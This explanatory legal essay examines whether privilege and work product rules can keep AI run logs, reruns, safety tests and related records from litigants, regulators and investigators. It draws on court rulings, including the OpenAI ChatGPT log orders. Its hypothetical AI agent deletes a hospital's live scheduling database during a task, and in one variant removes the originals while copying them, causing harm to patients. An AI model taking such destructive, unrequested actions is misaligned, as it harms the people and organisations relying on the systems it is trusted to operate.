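# Can legal privilege keep records of AI involvement from regulators, litigants and incident investigators?

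## What does legal privilege protect, and which records does an AI incident leave behind?

Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain material from people who could otherwise demand it, such as opponents in a lawsuit, prosecutors and government agencies. In US federal law it takes two main forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work product protection covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares because they expect litigation. Lawyers often call both "privilege" and claim both for the same document, but the two have different requirements, and an opponent who shows enough need can sometimes overcome work product protection.

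Privilege matters for artificial intelligence because most of the evidence about what an AI system did is in records: its prompts, its outputs, its run log (a record of inputs, outputs, actions and times), earlier test results, and reports on what went wrong. After a serious failure, a company often puts lawyers in charge of the inquiry. Some of these records then go to the lawyers, and others are written because the lawyers asked for them. How much the company may withhold depends on rules that courts developed for letters, interviews and paper files.

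### Discovery, subpoenas and waiver

Before trial in a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests, a stage called discovery. A party can send written questions, request documents and question witnesses under oath. A subpoena is a formal order to testify or produce documents. It can apply to people who are not parties to the lawsuit, and a court can punish those who ignore it. Many agencies can make similar demands in their own investigations, even when no lawsuit is pending.

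Privilege is a ground for refusing such demands, but its holder can waive it, meaning lose it, by disclosing the protected material or using it as part of their own case. In *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025), a case about a utility's internal investigations into bribery, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a client who voluntarily tells an outsider the substance of legal advice generally waives attorney-client privilege. Work product protection, by contrast, generally survives unless the disclosure goes to an adversary.

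### Attorney-client privilege

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal trial judge in New York, had to decide whether a defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot were privileged. He began with the usual three elements. Privilege protects a communication between a client and an attorney that they intended to keep confidential, did keep confidential, and made to obtain or provide legal advice. Courts in the western states use a longer, eight-part test, which Graber (2025) set out for the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, in *Greer v. County of San Diego*. That test makes explicit that the lawyer must be acting as a lawyer. In Judge Graber's example, a meeting with counsel to fill in basketball brackets does not become privileged because someone labels it a legal consultation.

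Sending an existing unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged either. Rakoff called this black-letter law.

The party claiming the privilege must prove both that a lawyer-client relationship existed and that the communication was privileged. Federal courts read the privilege narrowly because every successful claim removes relevant evidence from the case. State rules can differ, and they sometimes apply in federal court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, state law governs privilege in a civil case wherever it governs the underlying claim. The difference can decide the outcome. The Orange County Bar Association pointed out in a commentary that in *United States v. Ruehle* (2009), the trial court and the Ninth Circuit placed the burden of proof on opposite parties and reached opposite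 results.

The leading case for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win government business. To investigate, Upjohn's general counsel and outside lawyers sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, then interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave a copy of the report to the tax authorities, who then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

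The difficulty was deciding who counts as the client when the client is a company. An individual client both knows the facts and acts on the advice, but in a company different people often do these things. The lower court had confined the privilege to a "control group" of senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior and middle-ranking employees can cause a company serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened, so a lawyer who cannot hear from them in confidence cannot advise the company properly. The justices declined to set a general rule and relied on the facts of the case. Employees had spoken to the company's lawyers at their superiors' direction, about matters within their own duties, knowing that the purpose was legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential.

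The government argued that companies facing liability would consult lawyers even without a privilege. The Court answered that their investigations would be shallower without it. It added that the same reasoning would apply to individuals in legal trouble, who also have every reason to talk to a lawyer, yet the law protects those conversations. The Court offered no evidence for its prediction that companies would investigate less deeply, though much of the case for corporate privilege depends on it.

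The lower court had also feared a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court answered that the privilege protects communications but not the facts in them, a distinction that matters a great deal after any accident. An employee can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer, but she cannot refuse to say what she saw and did merely because she has also told the lawyer. The Court reasoned that this left the government no worse off than if the interviews had never taken place. Upjohn had given the government the names of the people interviewed, and tax agents had already questioned about 25 of them. Reading Thomas's notes would have been more convenient, but the Court did not think convenience was a good enough reason to override the privilege.

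This reassurance depends on how easily the facts can be obtained another way. In Upjohn, the government complained that the witnesses were scattered across the globe and that the company had forbidden them to answer questions it considered irrelevant, but there were still witnesses to question.

### Work product protection

Much of a lawyer's work falls outside attorney-client privilege, including interviews with witnesses who are not clients and notes that the lawyer never sends to anyone. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether an opponent could get such material just by asking for it.

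On 7 February 1943 the tug *J. M. Taylor* sank while helping to tow a railroad car float across the Delaware River at Philadelphia. Five of the nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm, and one of its lawyers, Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors. He also interviewed other people and sometimes made notes. A claimant suing over one of the deaths asked for exact copies of all written statements by crew members and a detailed account of all oral ones. Fortenbaugh and the owners refused. The trial court held them in contempt and ordered them to jail until they complied.

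The Supreme Court agreed with the claimant that attorney-client privilege does not cover what a lawyer learns from a witness while preparing for litigation, but it still denied the request. It reasoned that lawyers need some privacy to gather and sift information, form theories and plan a strategy. If opponents could read the results on demand, lawyers would leave much of their work unwritten and clients would get worse advice. Justice Jackson wrote separately that a lawyer forced to hand over his own version of a witness's story might have to testify to defend it, perhaps against his chief witness.

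The claimant was not losing much, in the Court's view. The survivors had testified at a public hearing, the owners had answered his other questions about the sinking, and he was free to interview the witnesses himself. His lawyer admitted that he wanted the oral statements only to prepare for examining witnesses and to be sure he had overlooked nothing. (A company in the tug owners' position today would probably claim attorney-client privilege too, since *Upjohn* later brought employees' statements to company lawyers within it.)

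Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now contains most of this doctrine. It applies to documents and tangible things that a party or its representative prepared, or had someone prepare, in anticipation of litigation or for trial. In the wording the Supreme Court quoted in *Upjohn*, a representative may be a lawyer, consultant, insurer or agent. To decide whether a document was prepared in anticipation of litigation, the Sixth Circuit looks at whether the party or its lawyer created it "because of" a reasonable expectation of litigation rather than for ordinary business purposes. A report that a railway fills in after every derailment, whether or not anyone is likely to sue, would fail this test. Judges disagree about how closely a lawyer must be involved. Rakoff limited the protection to material prepared by counsel or at counsel's direction, and openly disagreed with another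 New York federal ruling that had not set this limit.

The strength of work-product protection depends on what the material contains. Factual work product is recorded information, such as a witness's signed statement or an engineer's measurements. Opinion work product shows a lawyer's thinking, such as which questions the lawyer considered important, which witness the lawyer considered unreliable, and possible theories of the case.

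An opponent can get factual work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material to prepare its case and cannot obtain the substantial equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. *Hickman* gave the example of witnesses who are no longer available or are hard to reach. If an engineer measures a cracked boiler at the request of a company's lawyers and the company then scraps the boiler, an injured worker's own expert cannot repeat the measurement, so a court might well order the company to produce the readings. The court would still have to protect any notes on the same pages in which the lawyers assessed who was to blame.

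This ordinary kind of need is not enough to obtain opinion work product. Thomas's interview notes in *Upjohn* recorded the questions he thought important, the substance of the answers, and his beliefs about what they meant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government would need "a far stronger showing of necessity" to see such notes, but did not decide whether any showing could be enough. Some lower courts had said that none could.

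A company must therefore first show that a document qualifies as work product, and the person requesting it must then show why it should be disclosed anyway. The legal treatise *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product-Immunity* describes attorney-client privilege, by contrast, as absolute in most jurisdictions, in the sense that substantial need cannot overcome it. A company would thus rather have a sensitive document count as a communication with its lawyer than as factual work product.

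### An invented incident at a hospital

A hypothetical running example shows how these rules apply. A company supplies an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, and a hospital gives the agent access to its systems. The agent deletes the hospital's scheduling database. Patients miss appointments and operations, and some are harmed. The company's general counsel, its chief in-house lawyer, leads the inquiry and hires an outside law firm.

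Five records exist:

- Record A is the agent's run log, which holds 40,000 events.
- Record B consists of reruns of the failure, for which lawyers wrote the prompts.
- Record C is a set of safety tests that the company carried out before the incident, at its legal department's request.
- Record D is a forensic report, a technical account of how the deletion happened, by a consultant whom the outside law firm hired.
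- Record E is counsel's confidential memo advising the company's directors on whether the company is liable and how it should respond.

Three parties ask for all five records. An injured patient who has sued the company asks for them in discovery. A regulator wants to know whether the company broke the law. An accident investigator wants to find the cause so that the same thing does not happen elsewhere.

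### Counsel's memo of advice (record E)

The company can clearly withhold Record E from the patient because the memo is a confidential communication between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. Attorney-client privilege applies however much the patient needs the memo. The memo is also opinion work product, since counsel wrote it in anticipation of lawsuits and it consists largely of legal judgment. Work-product protection could matter if the directors later showed the memo to an outsider such as the company's auditor. In *FirstEnergy*, the judges held that anything the utility had given its independent auditor would at least remain protected as work product, because the auditor was not an adversary.

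Suppose the memo includes the sentence "In March an engineer gave the agent permission to delete tables, and nobody reviewed the change." The patient cannot see that sentence, but her lawyer can question the engineer under oath about what he did in March and who reviewed it, and can ask for the original record of the permission change. That record existed before any lawyer was involved, and attaching a copy to the memo does not protect it.

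The patient might ask for only the memo's factual passages, with the advice blacked out. The investors suing FirstEnergy similarly argued that its lawyers' investigations had conveyed only facts. The Sixth Circuit accepted that a lawyer cannot conceal a fact by telling it to a client, but rejected this argument because there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts". The lawyers had worked out what happened in order to advise on whether it was lawful and what might follow. The ruling stands, and Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025) reported that no judge on the court had asked for a rehearing.

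The judges disagreed on this point in *Greer*, a case about a sheriff's department's internal reviews of deaths in a San Diego jail. Judge Graber, writing for the majority, held that the review reports were privileged in full. She wrote that legal advice includes both a lawyer's view of liability for a past event and recommendations for avoiding future liability. On that reasoning, privilege protects a passage in record E about tightening the agent's permissions as much as it protects the rest of the record. Judge Koh, dissenting in part, would have required the county to redact the privileged passages and release the remainder, some of which was already public. Koh also voted to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit refused in August 2025. The dissent applies more strongly to review reports, some of which recorded no lawyer as present, than to a memo that counsel wrote to give advice. But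 if record E came with a purely factual appendix, a judge who shared Koh's view might well order the company to release the appendix.

By default, privilege limits what a regulator or accident investigator can demand, just as it limits what the patient can demand. In *Upjohn*, a federal agency issued a tax summons, and the Supreme Court treated it as subject to the traditional privileges. A particular agency may have wider powers under its own statute, but that is a separate question.

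Whether privilege protects the other four records depends on rules explained below. The agent, not a client or lawyer, wrote the run log (record A) in the ordinary course of its work. Lawyers wrote the prompts for the reruns (record B), but a machine produced the outputs. The company may have had both engineering and legal reasons for the safety tests (record C), so their status depends on how courts treat mixed purposes. A consultant wrote the forensic report (record D), and attorney-client privilege covers a consultant's work, if at all, through the Kovel doctrine. Under this US rule, the privilege can cover a non-lawyer whose help the lawyer needs to advise the client.

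## Are the logs an AI system writes as it runs privileged?

Record A, the hospital agent's run log, is the most direct evidence of how the deletion happened, and the company will rarely be able to withhold it as privileged. This is less clear if the agent was working for the company's lawyers at the time. A patient entitled to the log may still never see it, because companies often delete such records within weeks.

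### What a run log holds

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to work out how to investigate accidents involving AI agents. They sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from the way developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what it did, such as overlooking an input or carrying out a plan badly. (They use the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.) They then list the records an investigator would need to test each kind of cause. Applied to the hospital, the main ones are these:

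| Field | What it contains | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the agent | Whether the company had told it to ask before deleting anything |
| User prompt | The request for this particular task | Whether a hospital employee asked for a clean-up, and how vaguely |
| Tool calls and results | Commands to other software, and the replies | Which command deleted the tables, and whether a warning came back |
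| Reasoning text | What the model wrote while working out its next step | Whether the agent mistook the live database for a test copy |
| Model version | The exact model and surrounding software in use | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Permissions | The accounts and powers the agent had | Whether it should have been able to delete tables at all |
| Times and identifiers | When each event happened, and in which session | The order of events, and who or what set them off |

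Reasoning text can reveal a lot about all three groups of causes. If the agent had written that the tables looked like an old test copy, an investigator would suspect a misunderstanding before, say, a malicious instruction hidden in an email. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process behind its actions, so an investigator would want to check it against the tool calls.

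Some of these fields may not be in the run log. Ezell and colleagues list version histories and access rights under system documentation and tool information, which a company may well keep in other files. A patient who asked only for "the run log" might not get the record of the engineer's permission change in March.

Investigators may also want to rerun the failure. They need the complete input, the same model version and the same settings to do this, and even then the agent may behave differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, add that a provider may silently update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation. They propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behavior and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material that produced it. They also rank the evidence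 by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the processors running the model comes first, since it may be overwritten within a single request, and the training data comes last. The full text that the system assembled for the model is second. It usually disappears when the request ends unless something saves it, and the run log is often the only place where it survives.

Several organizations may each hold part of the record. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, a financial firm has the logs and tool records of an assistant it bought, the model's provider has the model and its training data, and an outside regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs. The hospital may also have its own copy of part of record A, and the patient can subpoena that copy whatever the company says about its own.

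### The pre-existing documents rule

A claim of attorney-client privilege over record A fails on the first element, because the log is not a communication between the company and its lawyers. Software produced it automatically, before anyone knew of a problem to ask a lawyer about.

Having the engineers send the whole log to the general counsel, marked "privileged and confidential", would not make it privileged. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), taxpayers under investigation had obtained their accountants' working papers and passed them to their lawyers, and the tax authorities demanded the papers from the lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if the authorities could have obtained a document from the client, they could also obtain it from the lawyer. The privilege exists to encourage clients to tell lawyers things they might otherwise keep to themselves, and that purpose does not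 cover documents that already exist. A lawyer can still refuse to hand over a document if the client could have refused. This sometimes helps individuals, who may have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, but US companies have no such right.

The Court's reasoning applies well to a run log. The agent would have recorded its 40,000 events whether or not the company could keep them secret, so disclosure does not make anyone less candid with a lawyer. But it could lead companies to keep less detailed logs. I expect this effect to be limited because engineers need logs to repair and secure their products, but privilege law does not prevent companies from logging less.

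Work product protection does not help the company much either. The agent logs every task in the same way, including the thousands that go well, so expected litigation was not the reason for the log. Under the official notes to Rule 26, the protection does not cover material assembled in the ordinary course of business or under public requirements unrelated to litigation. It would not help much to argue that the company's lawyers designed the logging system with future lawsuits in mind, because almost every business record might be useful in a lawsuit one day, and by that standard the railway's routine derailment reports would qualify too. The company would have a better argument for extra logging that its lawyers switched on after the deletion to gather evidence for the cases they now expected.

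If the lawyers pick out 60 of the log's 40,000 events and write comments beside them, the comments are opinion work product, and the choice of events may be too. The patient still gets all 40,000 events, without the lawyers' markings. So does the regulator or the accident investigator, if it has the legal power to demand documents.

### The orders to produce ChatGPT logs

Courts have already ordered OpenAI to hand over a large number of logs, although in a copyright case and not after an accident. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20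 million.

OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that such conversations made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, which would be 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million.

On 7 November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations at issue. OpenAI was already removing identifying details from them, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use what they received. She found that OpenAI had not explained why these safeguards were inadequate. She also pointed to a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which a California judge had ordered production of a full sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample. In December she refused to reconsider,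 adding that even conversations unrelated to news were relevant because OpenAI's defense relied on the many other ways people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, arguing mainly that the order exposed the private lives of people who had no part in the case. Removing names and contact details does not remove a medical history or a confidential trading strategy, and reporters had once identified a user from search queries that AOL had supposedly made anonymous. OpenAI also argued that nearly all the conversations had only a general connection to the case, and that its own search proposal would have met the publishers' needs with far less intrusion.

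Privilege came up only in passing. OpenAI noted that the conversations included "even privileged information belonging to ChatGPT users", as one example of what people outside the lawsuit stood to lose. It did not claim that the logs were privileged as its own legal material. According to OpenAI, the publishers had raised work product as a reason for not agreeing to its search proposal. They may have feared that their search terms would reveal what their lawyers were looking for.

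District Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that he found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the documents' relevance. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court blocked the bulk handover of wiretapped calls. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein answered that the government had recorded those callers secretly, and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT users had voluntarily shared their messages with OpenAI. He also found no rule that a judge must choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

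In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she would give fuller reasons later.

These rulings support disclosure of record A only indirectly, since none of them rejected a claim that the logs themselves were privileged. But OpenAI fought the orders hard and had every reason to make that claim if it thought it could succeed. The rulings are more useful for showing which objections remain when privilege is unavailable. Record A probably contains other patients' names and appointments, so a judge could have the company remove identifying details and could limit who may read the log. Sampling can show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but it would suit record A poorly because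 it might omit the one event, among the agent's 40,000, that explains the deletion.

A log can also contain someone else's privileged material. If the hospital's lawyer had pasted a letter of advice into the agent, the hospital could ask the court to protect that passage, unless pasting it into an AI system had already destroyed its confidentiality. The company could not withhold the rest of the log on that ground.

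### An agent that works for the legal department

Now suppose the company's legal department is using the agent. The company is in a billing dispute with the hospital, and one of the company's lawyers tells the agent to collect evidence from the scheduling database. While copying the appointment tables, the agent deletes the originals. The agent's run log is both a record of a lawyer preparing a case and the main evidence of an accident.

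The company would argue that the whole log exists because of the billing dispute, and that the lawyer's instructions show what she considered important. The patient would argue that the software logs every task in the same way, whoever assigns it, and that deleting a table is not legal work. Both arguments have some merit, and the OpenAI orders give little guidance, because the conversations in the 20 million sample came from consumer accounts and nobody argued that OpenAI's lawyers had created them.

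I think the patient should get the log entries that record the deletion. Even if a court treated the entire log as work product, those entries would be factual, and she could obtain them by showing substantial need and no reasonable substitute. Her case for need is strong. In *Upjohn* the government could question the employees who knew what had happened, but here there may be no human witness to the deletion, and the database that might have shown its effects is gone. However, if the lawyer's instructions reveal the lawyer's view of the billing case, they are opinion work product, and the usual showing of need will not be enough to obtain them.

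A judge could try to separate the two by redaction. Suppose event 101 is the lawyer's instruction to look for appointments that contradict the hospital's cardiology invoices, event 102 is the command that copied the tables, and event 104 is the command that deleted them. The company could black out event 101 but would release events 102 and 104, with their times, the account the agent used and the database's replies. The patient would learn what the agent did and when, but nothing about the billing case.

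Event 103, between the two commands, is reasoning text. The agent wrote that the hospital's invoices looked weakest in cardiology, so it needed a full copy of those tables and would remove the old ones to make room. The comment on the invoices is close to legal analysis, and the plan to remove the old tables explains the accident. A careful editor could separate them here, but a long log may contain hundreds of such passages, and the company's own lawyers would decide what to cut. Even plain commands can reveal strategy, since a search command contains the search terms.

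Redaction works worst when the lawyer's instruction caused the accident. Suppose the lawyer had written, "Copy what helps us and clear out the rest." If the company blacks that out, the patient sees an agent deleting a database for no apparent reason, and cannot tell whether the instruction was careless or the agent misinterpreted it. Her expert also cannot reproduce the failure without the complete input. The patient could argue that "clear out the rest" was an order to operate software, and no more legal advice than Judge Graber's basketball brackets. That seems right for those four words, but the argument is harder to make for the first half of the sentence, and the agent acted on both halves together.

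### Deleted logs

The rules on privilege don't help a patient if the log no longer exists. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. Such terms protect privacy and save storage, but a patient may not discover until months later that a missed appointment delayed her diagnosis, and by then there may be no log to request.

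US law requires a party to keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects litigation. The company in the example probably reached that point on the day of the deletion or very soon after. Its lawyers should then have told the engineers to stop any automatic erasure.

The OpenAI case shows how hard this can be for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT logs. At a hearing that month, Wang described a hypothetical user who found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete his history. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) cited that example again on 16 May when it refused to reconsider its preservation order. If people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining chats would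 make infringement look rarer than it was.

Wang's order, issued three days earlier, required OpenAI to preserve and set aside output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws gave people a right to erase (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). Stein left the order in place in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

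The two sides later agreed to end the general duty. The court approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, with effect from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample of 20 million chats left out deleted and temporary ones. The sample therefore can't be used to answer Wang's question about whether infringing users were more likely to delete their chats.

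Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for litigation, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

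In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in the joint case, asked for sanctions under this and other rules. They allege that OpenAI failed to preserve relevant logs for more than a year after they sued, kept deleting them after the May 2025 order, and deleted or compressed billions of conversations. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample, to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the company did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

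The publishers treat deletion and compression together, but they may be different under Rule 37(e). OpenAI had told the court that it could decompress and search stored conversations, though only with considerable work. Under the rule, information is not lost if a company can still recover it, however expensive the recovery. The publishers' other complaint, that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its data, would have to be based on different rules.

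For record A, any penalty depends largely on when and why the log disappeared. If the company's system erased it automatically on day 30 because nobody thought to stop it, a judge might let the patient tell the jury about the missing log, or prevent the company from arguing that the log would have cleared it. If a manager let the deadline pass on purpose, the jury could presume that the log would have hurt the company's case. If the log expired before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, there would probably be no penalty. Rule 37(e) also leaves a gap for zero-retention contracts, because a provider that never stored the data has not lost it, and the rule does not require anyone to create records. Nor does the rule directly help an accident investigator who is not a party to a lawsuit.

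### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to make and keep logs before anything has gone wrong. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which cover certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and emergency triage, and certain regulated products. Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarize Article 12 as requiring these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Both must generally keep the logs for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum.

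These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even then, a European hospital's scheduling agent might fall outside the Act's high-risk category, because the list of sensitive uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary appointments. If the agent did qualify, six months could still be too short for a patient whose injury came to light slowly. But the duty would help someone seeking the logs in a US lawsuit, because a company that kept a log to comply with Article 19 would struggle to persuade a judge that it had made the log because it expected litigation.

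## Could an AI system count as a lawyer's assistant, so that privilege covers it?

In the version of the hospital accident where a company lawyer had the agent collect evidence for a billing dispute, the patient might still get the log by showing substantial need. If the agent counted as the lawyer's assistant, however, attorney-client privilege would cover its communications with the lawyer, and she could not overcome that privilege by showing need. The privilege extends to some people who help lawyers. Courts worked out which ones in cases about accountants and bankers, and judges have only begun to consider what those cases mean for software.

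### The accountant in the law firm

Kovel, a former federal tax agent, had worked since 1943 for the tax law firm Kamerman & Kamerman. In September 1961 a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating a client of the firm named Hopps. Prosecutors asked Kovel why Hopps had given him a statement of his assets and liabilities, and Kovel refused to answer. His side argued that anything a client told a law firm's employee was privileged, and the prosecutors argued that nothing a client told an accountant could be. The trial judge sided with the prosecutors, told Kovel "I'm not going to listen" when he tried to explain, and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

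On appeal, Judge Friendly (1961) rejected both positions in *United States v. Kovel*, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. If being on the payroll were enough, a law firm could employ accountants, scientists or investigators and shield whatever clients told them, even when they were "operating under their own steam". But lawyers cannot work without help, and the government already accepted that the privilege survives when a secretary or messenger handles a client's words. Friendly saw no reason to limit the privilege to communications involving clerical staff.

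Friendly explained why using the example of a client who speaks a foreign language. The lawyer might send the client to an interpreter for a literal translation. A lawyer who knows a little of the language might have a more fluent employee sit in, or the client might bring someone to do the same job. Or the lawyer might send the client to a non-lawyer who speaks the language, interviews the client alone and reports back with a summary, "perhaps drawing on his own knowledge in the process". Friendly thought the privilege should cover all these arrangements, because in each the client is trying to tell a lawyer their story in confidence. An accountant who helps a lawyer follow a complicated tax story is doing the same work as an interpreter, because accounting can be as foreign to a lawyer as another language.

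The assistant's help must serve the lawyer's advice. A client who wants only accounting, or who wants the accountant's opinion and not the lawyer's, has no privilege. The order of events can also matter. If Hopps had told his own accountant about a sale and consulted a lawyer afterwards, the grand jury could ask about the conversation with the accountant. If he had gone to the lawyer first, and the lawyer had sent him to an accountant to go through the figures, privilege would cover what he told the accountant. Friendly admitted that this distinction might look arbitrary, but federal law gave accountants no privilege of their own, and he did not want lawyers to be able to create one by hiring them.

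The court never decided whether Kovel could keep silent. Nobody had established how Hopps came to deal with Kovel rather than Kamerman, so the judges set aside the contempt sentence and sent the case back for the trial judge to find out. Friendly expected such questions to be hard and remarked that trial judges could scarcely leave them to computers.

### Where the Kovel doctrine stops

In 1989 the bank Goldman Sachs offered Paramount, the entertainment company, an investment designed to produce tax losses. Paramount's tax counsel, Meyers, then spoke several times with David Ackert, one of the bankers, to learn the details he needed to advise the company. When the tax authorities later summoned Ackert to testify, Paramount claimed these conversations were privileged, and a magistrate judge agreed.

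In *United States v. Ackert*, Leval (1999) reversed that ruling for the Second Circuit. He held that the privilege did not apply even if the conversations had significantly helped Meyers give legal advice, because it protects communications between client and lawyer, not everything relevant that a lawyer learns elsewhere. Meyers had wanted Ackert to provide facts that Paramount did not have, rather than to explain something Paramount had told Meyers.

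The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, considered a less clear-cut arrangement three years later. William and Patricia Cavallaro owned a toolmaking company, and their sons owned a company that sold the glue-dispensing machines it made. The family merged the companies in 1995 and sold the combined company the next year for about $97 million. The tax authorities suspected that the merger had overvalued the sons' company to disguise a gift, and they demanded records from Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that the sons' company had hired. The parents replied that Ernst & Young had been assisting the parents' lawyers since a meeting in December 1994.

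In *Cavallaro v. United States*, Lynch (2002) rejected the parents' claim of privilege because neither the lawyers, the parents nor the sons had hired Ernst & Young to help with legal advice. She left open whether the lawyer or the client must always do the hiring. An engagement letter written a month before the meeting promised services only for the sons' company, and no document from the time recorded a change of role. The parents pointed out that the accountants had checked the lawyers' analysis against the accounting records, but Lynch considered that useful, not sufficient. Quoting a treatise, she required a helper to be "nearly indispensable" or to serve some specialized purpose in the communications between lawyer and client. She also wanted especially good evidence where the accountant had started work before the lawyer, since the lawyer's involvement might then be a pretext. A company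 that has used an AI agent for engineering for a year, and moves it to the legal department after an accident, would face the same suspicion.

Some courts still read the doctrine just as narrowly. In a letter ruling in the Zohar litigation, the Delaware Bankruptcy Court cited recent New Jersey decisions, including one about a data breach. Under those decisions, the outsider's role must be to translate, interpret or clarify communications between lawyer and client.

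These rulings differ in wording, but a company that wants to bring a helper within the privilege should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Was the client trying to get legal advice from a lawyer, and not some other service from the helper?
2. Did the lawyer need the helper's skill in order to understand the client, beyond finding it convenient?
3. Was the helper working on what the client supplied, and not bringing in facts that the client lacked?
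4. Did everyone involved keep the exchange confidential?

The company has to prove the answers, and *Cavallaro* shows how much depends on documents written at the time.

### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Bradley Heppner, the defendant in the case before Judge Rakoff, was an executive of GWG Holdings, a public company. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to write reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. FBI agents who searched his home in November 2025 seized about 31 of these documents. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in things they had told him, made the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded they had not told him to use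 Claude.

Rakoff knew of no earlier case on the question, and he ruled for the government. He reasoned first that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, and he considered that enough to decide the matter. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. For the same reason, he found that Heppner had waived any privilege in what his lawyers told him by typing it into Claude.

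Rakoff said the remaining ground, purpose, was a closer call, because Heppner's lawyers said his whole aim had been to talk to them. But since Heppner had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff thought the relevant question was whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when prosecutors tried asking, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

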